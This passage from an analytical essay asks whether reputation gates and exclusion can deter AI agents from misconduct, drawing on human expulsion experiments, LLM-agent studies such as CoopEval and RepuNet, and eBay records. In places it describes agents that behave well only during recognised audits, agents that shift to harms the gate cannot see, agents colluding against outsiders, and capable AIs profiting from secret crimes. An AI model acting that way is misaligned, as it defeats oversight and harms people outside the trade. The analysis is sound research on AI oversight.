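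People also disagree about whether the threat should target AI systems or the people who control them. Schneier argues that rules should bind the people and companies that control AI systems, because for the near future a human will always be responsible for what an AI does. The AI Rights Institute, an advocacy group that is building a reputation tracker for AI agents, takes the opposite view in *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*. It reasons that AI systems need compute as humans need food, so reputation could bind them as it binds people. It argues that holding only compute providers liable would drive the problem out of sight, because the AI systems themselves would still have no reason to behave well.

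Schneier's approach is enough when operators can control their agents. An operator that would lose valuable access has a reason to test its agent, limit its permissions or replace its model. But the threat of losing access does little good if the operator cannot predict or prevent its agent's misconduct. Neither approach has much influence on an operator that runs a model on its own machines and needs nothing from the participants.

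### Noticing and reporting harm

Premise 2 is weakest for the agent the gate is meant to control. An agent that cares only about access has no reason to avoid a harm that will never reach its record. It may even cause more of these harms if the gate penalizes visible misconduct. For example, it might pay every invoice on time and recover the cost by reselling the files.

A defender of the gate can reply that others don't have to notice every defection. With a discount factor of 0.9, access worth 30 points and permanent exclusion, thoroughly auditing one purchase in thirteen would deter a 2-point defection. But the audits have to be unpredictable and examine the right thing. Checking payments, however often, won't reveal that a buyer is reselling files, and an agent that can recognise an audit in progress will behave well only during audits.

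Premise 3 also brings in the raters' motives. Mayer and colleagues describe early research on persuasion that separated a speaker's expertise from any motive to lie. A rater may lack the expertise or have the motive. A buyer may honestly praise false data because it cannot tell they are false, and a competitor may complain about data it knows are good.

The betting court in *httpi* pays AIs for correctly predicting the human judge's ruling, so they need not care about either party. But the scheme still depends on the judges' integrity, because the bets don't reward fairness itself. If human judges tended to side with large companies, an AI that had learned this bias would win more money than one that judged every case on its merits. Judges would also have to interpret the short, plain-English constitution that everyone on httpi would be subject to. The paper's example of a first rule is "do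 not cause human pain," and a judge would have to decide whether that forbids an agent from sending a patient an accurate but distressing diagnosis.

### Power at the gate

Premise 4 is the least secure of the six when there is only one gate, because the threat of exclusion that deters an agent from misconduct also makes it willing to pay the gatekeeper. An agent that earns 3 points a round inside the network and nothing outside it would pay almost 3 points a round to stay. Such a fee would also weaken deterrence. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and one defection in ten leads to permanent exclusion. If the gatekeeper charges more than about 0.78 points a round, roughly a quarter of the agent's income, the threat of exclusion no longer deters a defection that gains 2 points. A gatekeeper that earns its income from fees and does not bear the losses from fraud might charge that much anyway.

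A gatekeeper could also use exclusion for censorship. A payment provider could tell agents to stop buying articles from a newspaper that had criticised it, and a selfish agent would comply if it valued network access more than the articles. A reader commenting on the AI Rights Institute essay warns that reputation systems can easily become "coercive infrastructure" if the wrong people control them.

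Even a well-meaning gatekeeper can make mistakes. Schneier notes that systems for trusting strangers must follow rules to work at scale, and that these rules embed prejudice and ignore context. A commenter on his essay adds that when an algorithm refuses someone a loan, there is no longer anyone to appeal to.

An appeal can strengthen deterrence as well as help the accused. In the earlier example, permanent exclusion failed to deter because of false convictions. An appeal that cleared nine out of ten innocent agents and one out of five guilty ones would restore deterrence there. It would have to be quick, because an agent that cannot trade while it waits is already being punished. It would also need a judge who gains nothing from the exclusion, which rules out the agent's competitors and probably the original gatekeeper.

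Competition between gatekeepers is another possible safeguard, because an agent that faces high fees, censorship or unfair judgements at one gate could move to another. But a cheat banned by a fair gatekeeper could move too. If detection is certain, a ban can deter cheating even when it covers only a small share of an agent's trade, which leaves room for many independent gatekeepers. If the gate catches only one defection in ten, the ban has to cover most of that trade. The gatekeepers then have to coordinate almost completely, which leaves agents with little protection from abusive ones.

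### Good for members, bad for outsiders

Cooperation in the port-data trade can harm people outside it, as when a sale of stolen data suits both buyer and seller. Tewolde makes the point more generally: agents can collude in ways that benefit participants at other people's expense. He therefore argues that people testing for cooperation should check who benefits and who is harmed, rather than assume that more cooperation is safer.

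The same mechanism can support collusion as well as honest trade. If ten sellers agree to double the price of port data, each could gain by undercutting the others, just as each could gain by sending junk. Sellers who run the registry can give a bad rating to anyone who lowers the price, and the exclusion condition determines whether that threat is enough to keep prices high. The registry would work as designed, but it would give excellent ratings to the colluding sellers and the worst record to a benevolent seller that lowered its price for the buyers' sake.

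Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, modelled a reputation that harms others. The chain store builds a reputation for ruinous price wars, so rivals stay away and customers lose the alternative those rivals would have offered. The mathematics does not distinguish a reputation for honesty from one for retaliation. Agents can also cooperate in more direct attacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on agents that had coordinated one.

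The natural remedy is to let outsiders complain, but they often lack evidence. A case in *httpi* relies on the signed logs of an interaction. A customer who paid twice the usual price has a log of the price but not of the sellers' agreement to charge it. Among human firms, competition authorities address this by demanding internal records and offering leniency to cartel members who confess. A court for agents would need similar powers, and the gatekeeper could not be one of the sellers.

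### Agents that outgrow the gate

Premise 6 concerns an agent's alternatives to the network, W in the exclusion condition. As the agent becomes able to earn more elsewhere, W rises and the threat of exclusion weakens. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one defection in ten leading to exclusion, the gate stops deterring a 2-point defection once the agent can expect more than about 26 percent of its present value outside the network. With certain detection, that threshold rises to about 93 percent. But a more capable agent may also be harder to catch and able to steal more at once, so greater capability could weaken deterrence through every term in the condition.

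Some writers still see lawful trade as the best way to live with powerful AIs whose goals differ from ours. They argue that an AI need not share human values to obey the law. If an AI of roughly human ability wanted only to have as many paperclips as possible and stole a factory, people would probably catch it and shut it down, and it would get no more paperclips. If it could own property and make contracts, it could buy or manufacture them openly. The AI Rights Institute cites a paper by the legal scholars Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), as showing that cooperation becomes more profitable than conflict after enough successful transactions. Advocates concede that lawful trade would not restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but they expect such goals to be rare.

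Critics answer that the paperclip-maker would do even better by trading lawfully and also committing profitable crimes in secret. If a crime had a 60 percent chance of doubling its wealth and a 40 percent chance of wiping it out, the AI's expected wealth would rise by 20 percent, so an AI that cared only about the average outcome would take the gamble. Critics also doubt that fear of punishment is why most people obey the law. People also have a strong desire to fit in, which an AI may lack. Advocates reply that the main reason people rarely scheme against each other is that societies have learned to make scheming unprofitable, and that an AI would face the same incentives. The two sides disagree, in effect, about how much of human cooperation is due to the threat of exclusion.

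Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, that might not be enough to protect humans. One objection compares our future to the present position of orangutans, which have gained nothing from voluntary exchange because they cannot take part in it, though it has been very good for people. If AIs were far more capable than us, we might similarly lose our land and resources through a series of legal steps. People also agree to trades that are bad for them, and an AI that understood these mistakes could profit from them without breaking a contract. Reputation-gated access would not prevent any of this, because it only punishes defection and no AI would have defected.

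Advocates of lawful trade reply with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better at everything can gain by specialising and buying the rest from others, so humans might always have something to sell. These advocates add that an AI would have little reason to attack people who no longer stood in its way, much as modern governments rarely see hunter-gatherers as rivals. Comparative advantage does show that very unequal partners can gain from trade, but not that humans would earn enough to live on, or that a much stronger partner would prefer buying their land to taking it. Stronger societies have often taken land from hunter-gatherers.

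The outcome also depends on whether AIs as a group need humans, not just on whether each AI needs the network. Many small agents might have good reasons to uphold a system that protects them from one another. But if they traded mostly with one another, they could maintain that system without humans. An agent excluded from the human-run network would then lose only what it gained from dealing with humans.

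## Experiments with people on reputation and expulsion

Most experiments on reputation and expulsion use the public goods game. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. In a group of four whose pool is doubled, for example, players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. If each player starts with ten dollars and they all contribute everything, each ends up with 20 dollars. A player who keeps the ten dollars while the other three contribute everything ends up with 25.

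### Voting people out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) divided 128 Brown University undergraduates into eight groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars, and each dollar contributed to the group's pool paid 20 cents to every member. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 dollars a round. Players could always see what each of the others contributed.

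In some games, the players could also vote to expel someone after each round except the last. If at least half of the group voted against a player, that player spent the rest of the game in a second group, which received half as much money and had no votes. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a small fee. Four groups played first without the vote and then with it, while the other four played twice with it.

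Without a vote to expel members, players contributed 67 percent of their money in the first round, 31 percent in the third and 8 percent in the last. Inexperienced groups that had the vote contributed 87 percent in the first round and between 90 and 94 percent from the second round to the fourteenth. These groups expelled an average of 2.25 of their 16 members, and 1.25 when they played again. Groups that had first played without the vote expelled an average of 4.5 once they had it.

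The threat of expulsion made people contribute more while it lasted. Removing low contributors would by itself have raised the average, but Cinyabuguma and colleagues could compare the same people in games with and without the vote. Of 52 players who were never expelled, 51 contributed more with the vote, and the other contributed everything in both games. (The count of 52 is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.5 expulsions, which would leave 46, but the pattern is clear either way.) Players who received some votes but stayed in the group also contributed more in the next round. Contributions collapsed in the fifteenth round, when nobody could vote any more.

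The collapse was much sharper than in experiments where players had talked to each other or where experimenters had grouped the cooperative ones together. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that relying on the threat of expulsion kept players from learning to trust each other. But groups that started a second game with the vote immediately returned to high contributions.

If all the players in the experiment had cared only about their own earnings and known this about each other, nobody would have voted to expel anyone. As Hirshleifer and Rasmusen warned, even a small voting fee removes the threat of expulsion in the last round, and then in each earlier round. The threat was credible because some players were willing to pay to remove free riders, or because others believed they were. Players who contributed more tended to cast fewer votes against low contributors, so the enforcers were not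 especially generous.

Losing a member matters more in a small group. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) tested expulsion in groups of six, with 96 students in Bonn. Each group played ten rounds with a vote on expelling members and ten without, and half of the groups played the voting rounds first. Each token in the pool paid 0.6 tokens to every member, so expelling one of the six cut the most each remaining member could earn from the pool by a sixth. Expelled players still received their ten tokens a round but no longer shared in the pool.

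The groups expelled 33 of the 96 players anyway over the ten rounds, nearly half of them in the first two. Those who remained contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens after the opening rounds. If expelled players are counted as contributing nothing, the average was still around 70 percent, while contributions without the vote fell sharply. The gain over the whole game is less certain, because a test on group averages that allowed for the lost members was significant only at the 7 percent level. The journal version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), reports that the vote raised contributions significantly except in the first and last rounds, and that its net effect on earnings was positive.

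Later experiments varied the rules of expulsion. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, many groups adopted an exclusion rule even when it reduced every member's income, and support for it grew over time. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote people out only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Some could also vote on punishing the remaining members after the tenth round, and this second threat raised contributions before that vote. Solda and Villeval studied players who return after an exclusion and found that cooperation then depends on how long the exclusion lasted and on what people believe the others intended by it. The exclusion condition includes the length of a ban but not its motive.

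### Reputation without a vote

In 2002, Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck published an experiment in which a bad reputation could cost players money, but nobody could expel them. In Hamburg, 114 first-year students played in groups of six under false names. In some rounds, they played a public goods game in which each could contribute 2.50 German marks or nothing. In others, each student in turn could give up 2.50 marks so that another received 4 marks. Before deciding, that student saw what the other had done in earlier rounds of both games.

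Nine groups played eight rounds of the public goods game first, and their contributions to the pool fell. Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, and their contributions did not decline significantly. Donors in these groups were more likely to refuse someone who had just failed to contribute to the pool. Refusing saved the donor money, which gave this punishment an advantage over a vote to expel.

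All the groups then played four more rounds of the public goods game. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow, and contributions fell in those groups but not in the others. All the groups were playing the same game with the same records, and differed only in whether the players thought someone might still use those records to refuse them help. The difference in contributions is therefore good evidence that fear of refusal had been sustaining them.

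In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) used a market much closer to the port-data trade. A buyer could send a seller 35 cents for an item worth 50 cents. The seller could then ship the item, at a cost of 20 cents, or keep the money without shipping. The 144 Penn State students each spent 30 rounds in one of three kinds of market, taking turns as buyer and seller. In the first, they traded with a new stranger each round and knew nothing about them. In the second, they also met only strangers, but buyers could see the seller's whole shipping record. In the third, they traded with the same partner throughout.

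Buyers paid 37 percent of the time among strangers, 56 percent with feedback and 83 percent with a fixed partner. Completed trades, in which the buyer paid and the seller shipped, were 2.8 times as common with feedback as among strangers, and about five times as common with fixed partners. Each market had only three sessions, and the difference in buying between strangers and feedback was not significant at the conventional 5 percent level (p = 0.08), though the other differences were clearer. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds of both the feedback and fixed-partner markets, although a few sellers still shipped when they had nothing left to gain from it.

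Standard theory predicts as much trade with feedback as with fixed partners, because a seller should not care which buyer will punish it. Bolton and colleagues attribute the lower trade with feedback partly to the buyers' own experience. When a seller had shipped its last order, buyers in the feedback market paid it about 67 percent of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58 percent if another seller had cheated them. Buyers' trust in an honest seller therefore depended partly on how its competitors had behaved. In a later laboratory market where sellers competed for buyers, most of the advantage of fixed partners disappeared.

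The other difficulty was that somebody had to buy first from sellers without a record:

| Seller's record in the feedback market | How often buyers paid | Buyer's average result (35 cents if not buying) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 77% | 31 cents |
| Shipped the last order | 65% | 40 cents |
| Did not ship the last order | 33% | 17 cents |

Buyers lost money on newcomers, and what they learned about a seller helped other buyers who met that seller later. They still paid newcomers often, perhaps because most newcomers appeared in the early rounds, when trust was highest. More calculating buyers might leave new sellers with no customers.

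The penalty for cheating was also modest. A seller gained 15 cents on an order by shipping and 35 by keeping the money. If buyers had kept paying at the rates in the table, a seller would have earned about 10 cents a round by always shipping and about 12 by always cheating. Buyers also looked further back than the last order, so a seller who always cheated would have earned less than that, but the small difference may help explain why so many trades were not completed even with feedback.

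### Information and the power to refuse

In the two expulsion experiments, players saw each other's contributions whether or not they could vote, so the vote alone explains the difference in contributions. Contributions still collapsed when players had this information but could not vote. In the market experiment, buyers could always decline to buy, so the record explains the difference between the two markets of strangers.

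*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) compared three versions of the public goods game. The 216 participants played six rounds of each version, in an order that varied between sessions. They played in groups of four and never met the same person twice within a game. In the basic version, players could not pass on information. In the gossip version, each player could send a note about one group member to that person's next partners. In the third version, players who received these notes could also vote to exclude one person from the coming round.

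Out of a possible 60 points, participants contributed an average of 17.5 in the basic game, 29.8 with gossip and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. The last figure counts excluded players as contributing nothing. Players were excluded for 15 percent of all turns, so those who did play contributed about 8.4 out of 10 points per turn. Gossip alone raised contributions, but they still fell from round to round, as they did in the basic game. They rose from round to round only when players could also exclude others.

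No version of the experiment had exclusion without gossip, so the results do not show the effect of exclusion alone. That effect would probably have been small, because players who had never met would have had to vote without knowing each other's past behavior.

Players used 85 percent of their chances to send a note in the gossip game and 82 percent in the game with exclusion, and they wrote mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. These results look more encouraging than Ali and Miller's argument that victims will keep quiet about a cheat, but in these games the note went directly to the cheat's next partners, and the sender had little to gain by staying silent.

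Exclusion for a single round also seems to have reformed players, since they contributed about as much as the others afterward. The expelled players in the Brown experiment soon stopped contributing, but they could not return, and their second group was always too small for contributing to be profitable.

Each person can also cut off a cheat on their own, without a group vote. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) describes an online experiment in which participants could change whom they were connected to. When they could do this often, cooperation stayed high, because people cut their links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that the 800 volunteers came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which makes them a more varied group than the students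 in the other experiments.

The freedom to choose partners matters more for cooperation than the shape of the network or the freedom to move. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Suri and Watts placed 24 people at a time in fixed networks, ranging from separate cliques to random connections, and found that the network's shape had no significant effect on contributions. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2015), Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez let players move around a grid instead of choosing their partners. Cooperators formed clusters that broke up within a few rounds, and mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation.

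### Easier conditions than a market

Because the experimenters controlled the rules, these studies can show cause and effect, but the rules also made free-riding easy to deter. In the Brown experiment, a player who contributed nothing while everyone else gave everything gained 8 experimental dollars, or 28 real cents. Expulsion cost a player about 20 experimental dollars in every remaining round. With ten rounds left, even a 4 percent chance of expulsion would have been enough to deter a player who cared only about money. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people behave when the threat is barely large enough to deter them, or when they could steal thousands of dollars.

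Detection was also nearly perfect. The computer recorded every contribution and every unshipped order, and it never marked an honest player as a cheat. Bolton and colleagues point out that their results overestimate what feedback can do when buyers have to volunteer it. None of the experiments let players do harm that their partners could not see, so none tested whether a gate shifts misconduct to hidden acts.

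Unselfish motives also helped sustain cooperation. Players paid to expel free riders even when doing so could not benefit them, and wrote notes that earned them nothing. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, note that earlier findings on changing networks have two possible explanations: selfish people may cooperate to attract good partners, or the effect may depend on people who care about others. Only the first would apply to AI agents that don't care about others.

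Above all, players could not change their names during a game. Buyers in the feedback market paid newcomers 77 percent of the time. If sellers could have taken a new name after every sale, one who always cheated would have gained about 27 cents a round, nearly three times as much as an honest seller with a good record. Buyers would presumably have learned to distrust newcomers, and honest newcomers would then have had to pay the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

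## Experiments with language-model agents

In experiments with people, unselfish motives make it hard to tell how well a gate would work among selfish agents. Testing language models can reduce this problem because researchers can instruct a model to pursue only its own points.

Early work of this kind tested one model at a time. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, agents played the donor game, in which one player gives up something so that another gains more. Agents saw only how their partner had treated the last agent it could give to, how that agent had treated the one before, and so on. Each model met only copies of itself, whereas an open market would mix models from different developers.

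Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested such a mixture. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, mostly in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to hand over more money while a business partner decided whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price between 2 and 5 dollars, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.

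When the agents met only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in one of four ways:

- **Repetition:** The same agents kept playing each other, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation:** Agents met new partners at random each round and saw what had happened in each partner's last three rounds. In a second version, the extended record, they also saw the recent rounds of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
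- **Mediation:** Agents could hand their decision to a program whose rule they knew in advance. For example, it might cooperate only if everyone had handed over their decision.
- **Contracts:** Agents could agree on payments to each other that depended on what each of them did.

Under mediation and contracts, the agents proposed and voted on the rules themselves. The scores below range from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

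| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

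The average combines very different results from different games. Reputation had a substantial effect in the trust game, which resembles the port-data trade because one side relies on the other not to keep everything. It had no benefit in the traveller's dilemma.

Reputation did best in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues left out of the average. Each hunter does best when both cooperate, so each only needs to be confident that the other will cooperate. Agents earned 4.96 points with the basic record, compared with 3.67 with no mechanism and 4.79 with repetition. The models may therefore have been able to use a record to predict what a partner would do, but less inclined to protect their own record when cheating would earn them more.

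### Cooperation was possible in theory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers another outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, selfish players can reach that outcome in equilibrium under any of the four mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means they can reach mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that players would have reason to carry out their threats if somebody did defect.

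In the proof for reputation, every agent starts out good and becomes permanently bad if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To apply this rule, an agent must be able to trace everyone's history back to the first round, so the full theorem holds only for an unlimited extended record.

The agents in the experiment saw only three rounds. A weaker result covers this case. Cooperation is an equilibrium, but players might not want to carry out their threats to punish defection. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator. If its partners then defect for three rounds, it loses 1 point in each. With an 80 percent chance of each further round, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points, so a selfish agent that expected this response would cooperate.

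However, universal defection remains an equilibrium too, and six different models had no way to agree on which outcome to expect.

### Why reputation lagged

The agents punished bad records but did not reward good ones. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Human buyers in Bolton and colleagues' market also favoured newcomers. Timing could explain the pattern in both experiments, because partners without a record appeared mostly or only at the start. But if agents in an open market treated strangers better than partners with a record of cooperation, an honest agent would benefit from changing its name.

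The agents also could not refuse a partner. They could punish a cheat only by defecting, and the basic record did not show whether the victim of a past defection had deserved it. The extended record could show this, but the agents cooperated even less with it, especially in the trust game. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. The agents had to work out from raw histories what a partner would do and how to respond, whereas a contract spelled out the new payoffs. With reputation, 58 percent of the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than with any other mechanism.

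In additional runs of the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when another round was less likely. This is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a shorter future should make a good record less valuable. The scoring may partly explain the result. Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, so the first round counted for about 30 percent of the score when the chance of another round was 70 percent, but about 13 percent when it was 90 percent. If cooperation faded after the first round, the score would be higher when another round was less likely, even if the agents behaved the same way in both cases. If the scoring is not the explanation, the agents were not weighing future trade as the exclusion condition assumes.

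Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these implementations, not to reputation in general. For example, the agents might have done better with a shared rule for judging histories. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single match-up.

CoopEval also leaves out hard exclusion by design. It requires that a mechanism leave players free to act as they would in the original game, which a gate that refuses access would not do. CoopEval's agents had to interpret the reputation record and impose the penalty themselves. With a gate, software could do both, and an agent would only have to recognise that it will lose access if it cheats. In this respect, a gate may be more like CoopEval's contracts, which changed the payoffs automatically, than its reputation records.

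### What selection would favour

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, disappeared. With repetition, mediation and contracts, the score rose to between 0.99 and 1.

They did not run this simulation for reputation because it requires a table of how well each model does against the others, which they could not sensibly build when partners changed every round. Their finding that selection favours cooperation therefore does not extend to reputation. Selection might also favour different models under reputation. Qwen3-30B and Claude earned the most with the basic record. The version of Gemini that did not reason earned the least, although it was among the best performers under the other three mechanisms.

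### Agents that cut off bad partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, obtained much higher cooperation with RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which agents can choose their partners. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini started with no connections. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It then decided whether to form, keep or cut a link to that partner, and whether to gossip about the partner to others. An agent that heard the gossip rated its credibility and could cut its own link to the agent being discussed.

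The agents faced three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the port-data trade. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and could reconsider every five rounds. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide an investment, the investor's money doubled, and the trustee could keep or break the agreement. Ren and colleagues ran each situation five times and stopped each run when cooperation had stabilised, so the number of rounds varied.

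They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent when they removed either reputation alone or the whole system, but their figures support this only for the whole system. Results with gossip alone varied widely between runs.

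In the agents' instructions, which appear in the longer 2025 version of the paper, Ren and colleagues described half of the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. If every agent counts equally in the 93 percent cooperation rate, the self-interested half must have cooperated at least 86 percent of the time, so RepuNet changed their conduct. But if the rate covers only the games that agents played, isolating defectors could also have raised it, because isolated agents might play less.

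Ren and colleagues found that agents with low reputations became isolated while cooperators formed clusters. But they did not test reputation without the ability to cut links, so their results do not show how much that ability contributed.

About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy programme was also positive, whereas people in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment wrote mostly about low contributors. A registry that relied on complaints would get little information from such agents. However, the agents may have had little to complain about, because a resident who stayed out of the programme had not cheated anyone in particular. The instructions may also have affected the tone, since they described sharing one's view with a friend as potentially "effective and constructive".

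### Why the two experiments disagree

The prisoner's dilemma allows the most direct comparison between CoopEval and RepuNet. With CoopEval's payoffs, each cooperative choice adds one point to the pair's total, so the score equals the share of cooperative choices, weighted toward early rounds. Without a mechanism, the share was about 10 percent in CoopEval and 9 percent in RepuNet. Reputation raised it to 36 or 41 percent in CoopEval and to 93 percent in RepuNet.

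The different payoffs in the two experiments do not explain this gap. In both, a selfish agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to cooperate if defecting would lead to mutual defection in every later round. The choice of models is probably not the main reason either. Ren and colleagues reran their prisoner's dilemma experiment with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cooperation reached 95 percent with both. CoopEval used different models, but some came from the same three developers.

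A more likely explanation is that RepuNet combined reputation with repetition, because agents could keep returning to partners they liked. Without gossip, agents knew only about partners they had met, yet cooperation fell by just 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of RepuNet's effect did not depend on warnings from third parties. RepuNet is more comparable to CoopEval's repetition, which produced 77 percent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

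This makes RepuNet weaker evidence for a reputation gate than it appears from its headline figures. A gate relies on strangers acting on one another's reports, which in RepuNet happened through gossip. Gossip might matter more in a large market, though, since each of RepuNet's twenty agents could soon learn about many of the others directly.

The instructions may explain even more of the gap. Control agents also remembered past events, but they did not assess their partners. RepuNet agents had to assess their partners and themselves on traits such as trustworthiness and willingness to help others. An agent that has just described itself as trustworthy may act accordingly, whether or not it expects to gain. CoopEval's agents were instructed to maximise their own points and received no reminder of these traits. A control group that wrote the same assessments but could not share them or use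 them to choose partners would help separate the effect of a threat from that of a reminder.

### New names and false ratings

In both experiments, every agent kept one name throughout. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that the analogy between people and language-model agents fails here, because an operator can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping its name. They compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, since the agent may behave differently each time under the same name. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents, and would rather constrain and monitor their actions directly.

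The experiments cannot refute Hu and colleagues' argument, because the experimenters gave each agent a fixed name and kept the same model behind it. But Hu and colleagues conclude too much when they argue that reputation works only if losing it hurts, which they trace to having a body that can suffer. The exclusion condition requires only that the agent, or the operator who configures it, chooses actions according to their consequences. A company has no body either, but its owners have reason to protect its reputation because they lose money when customers leave. The argument is therefore much stronger against records attached only to agents than against records attached to their operators.

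Neither experiment deliberately included dishonest raters. CoopEval showed agents accurate histories. RepuNet agents judged the credibility of gossip, but Ren and colleagues did not instruct any agent to spread false gossip.

Another experiment suggests that false ratings could fool agents. Tewolde describes a study that gave agents a score for how similar their decisions were to a partner's. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was arbitrary. Agents that accept a similarity score uncritically might also accept a reputation rating that somebody bought, although the two measure different things. Tewolde lists tests with deceptive adversaries as ongoing work.

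RepuNet's penalty is also milder than a ban by a payment provider. Each agent decides only about its own links, so an agent that loses one partner can keep others or look for new ones. RepuNet therefore does not show how agents would respond to the threat of a complete ban or how an agent excluded by mistake could recover.

### Why prompted games are weak evidence

No operator in these experiments lost money or customers when an agent cheated. The models pursued points only because their instructions made points the goal, so the experiments test whether a model can work out a selfish agent's best response or play a selfish agent. A deployed agent instead has a task, such as buying port data before noon, and whatever tendencies its training produced. It might not try to preserve its access unless its operator tells it to. Its training might also lead it to pay its bills even when no one would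 notice if it didn't.

The games also make the dilemma unusually easy to recognise. CoopEval's instructions explained the available actions and the rules, including that future partners would see the record. In a real market, an agent would have to work out for itself that skipping a payment counts as defection, that the seller might report it and that other sellers might act on the report. No penalty, however large, would deter an agent that missed any of these points.

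A model may also know the games from its training. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because their training data contained many examples of it. They removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels, but a model might still recognise the payoffs. A model that recognises a textbook game may respond differently to the same problem in practice, such as a dispute over an unpaid invoice.

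The agents' descriptions in RepuNet could also have produced some of the behaviour that the experiment measured. In the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested agents read that they often choose strategies that "maximize personal gains, even at the expense of others", so it is not surprising that many of them defected without RepuNet. That description makes their cooperation when RepuNet was in use more impressive, but a model that follows a description so readily might behave quite differently under another one.

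Operators can also adapt deployed agents to the gate. The CoopEval models had no special training for the games and no custom software around them, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such purpose-built agents for future research. An operator whose business depended on access might train its agent to pay promptly and check every delivery, but it could also train the agent to recognise which thefts the gate would not detect.

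## Records from marketplaces where reputation steers trade

Unlike the experiments, online marketplace records come from people who traded for a living or with their own money. The records show which sellers buyers chose and what they paid, but it is harder to tell whether ratings made sellers behave better or only steered buyers to honest sellers.

### What an established name is worth

Sellers with good ratings tend to get higher prices on eBay, but they may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or stock better goods. To isolate the effect of reputation, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had positive ratings from more than 2,000 users and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and assembled 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage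 postcards. A random device chose which lot in each pair he would sell under his established name, and he listed the two lots in different weeks.

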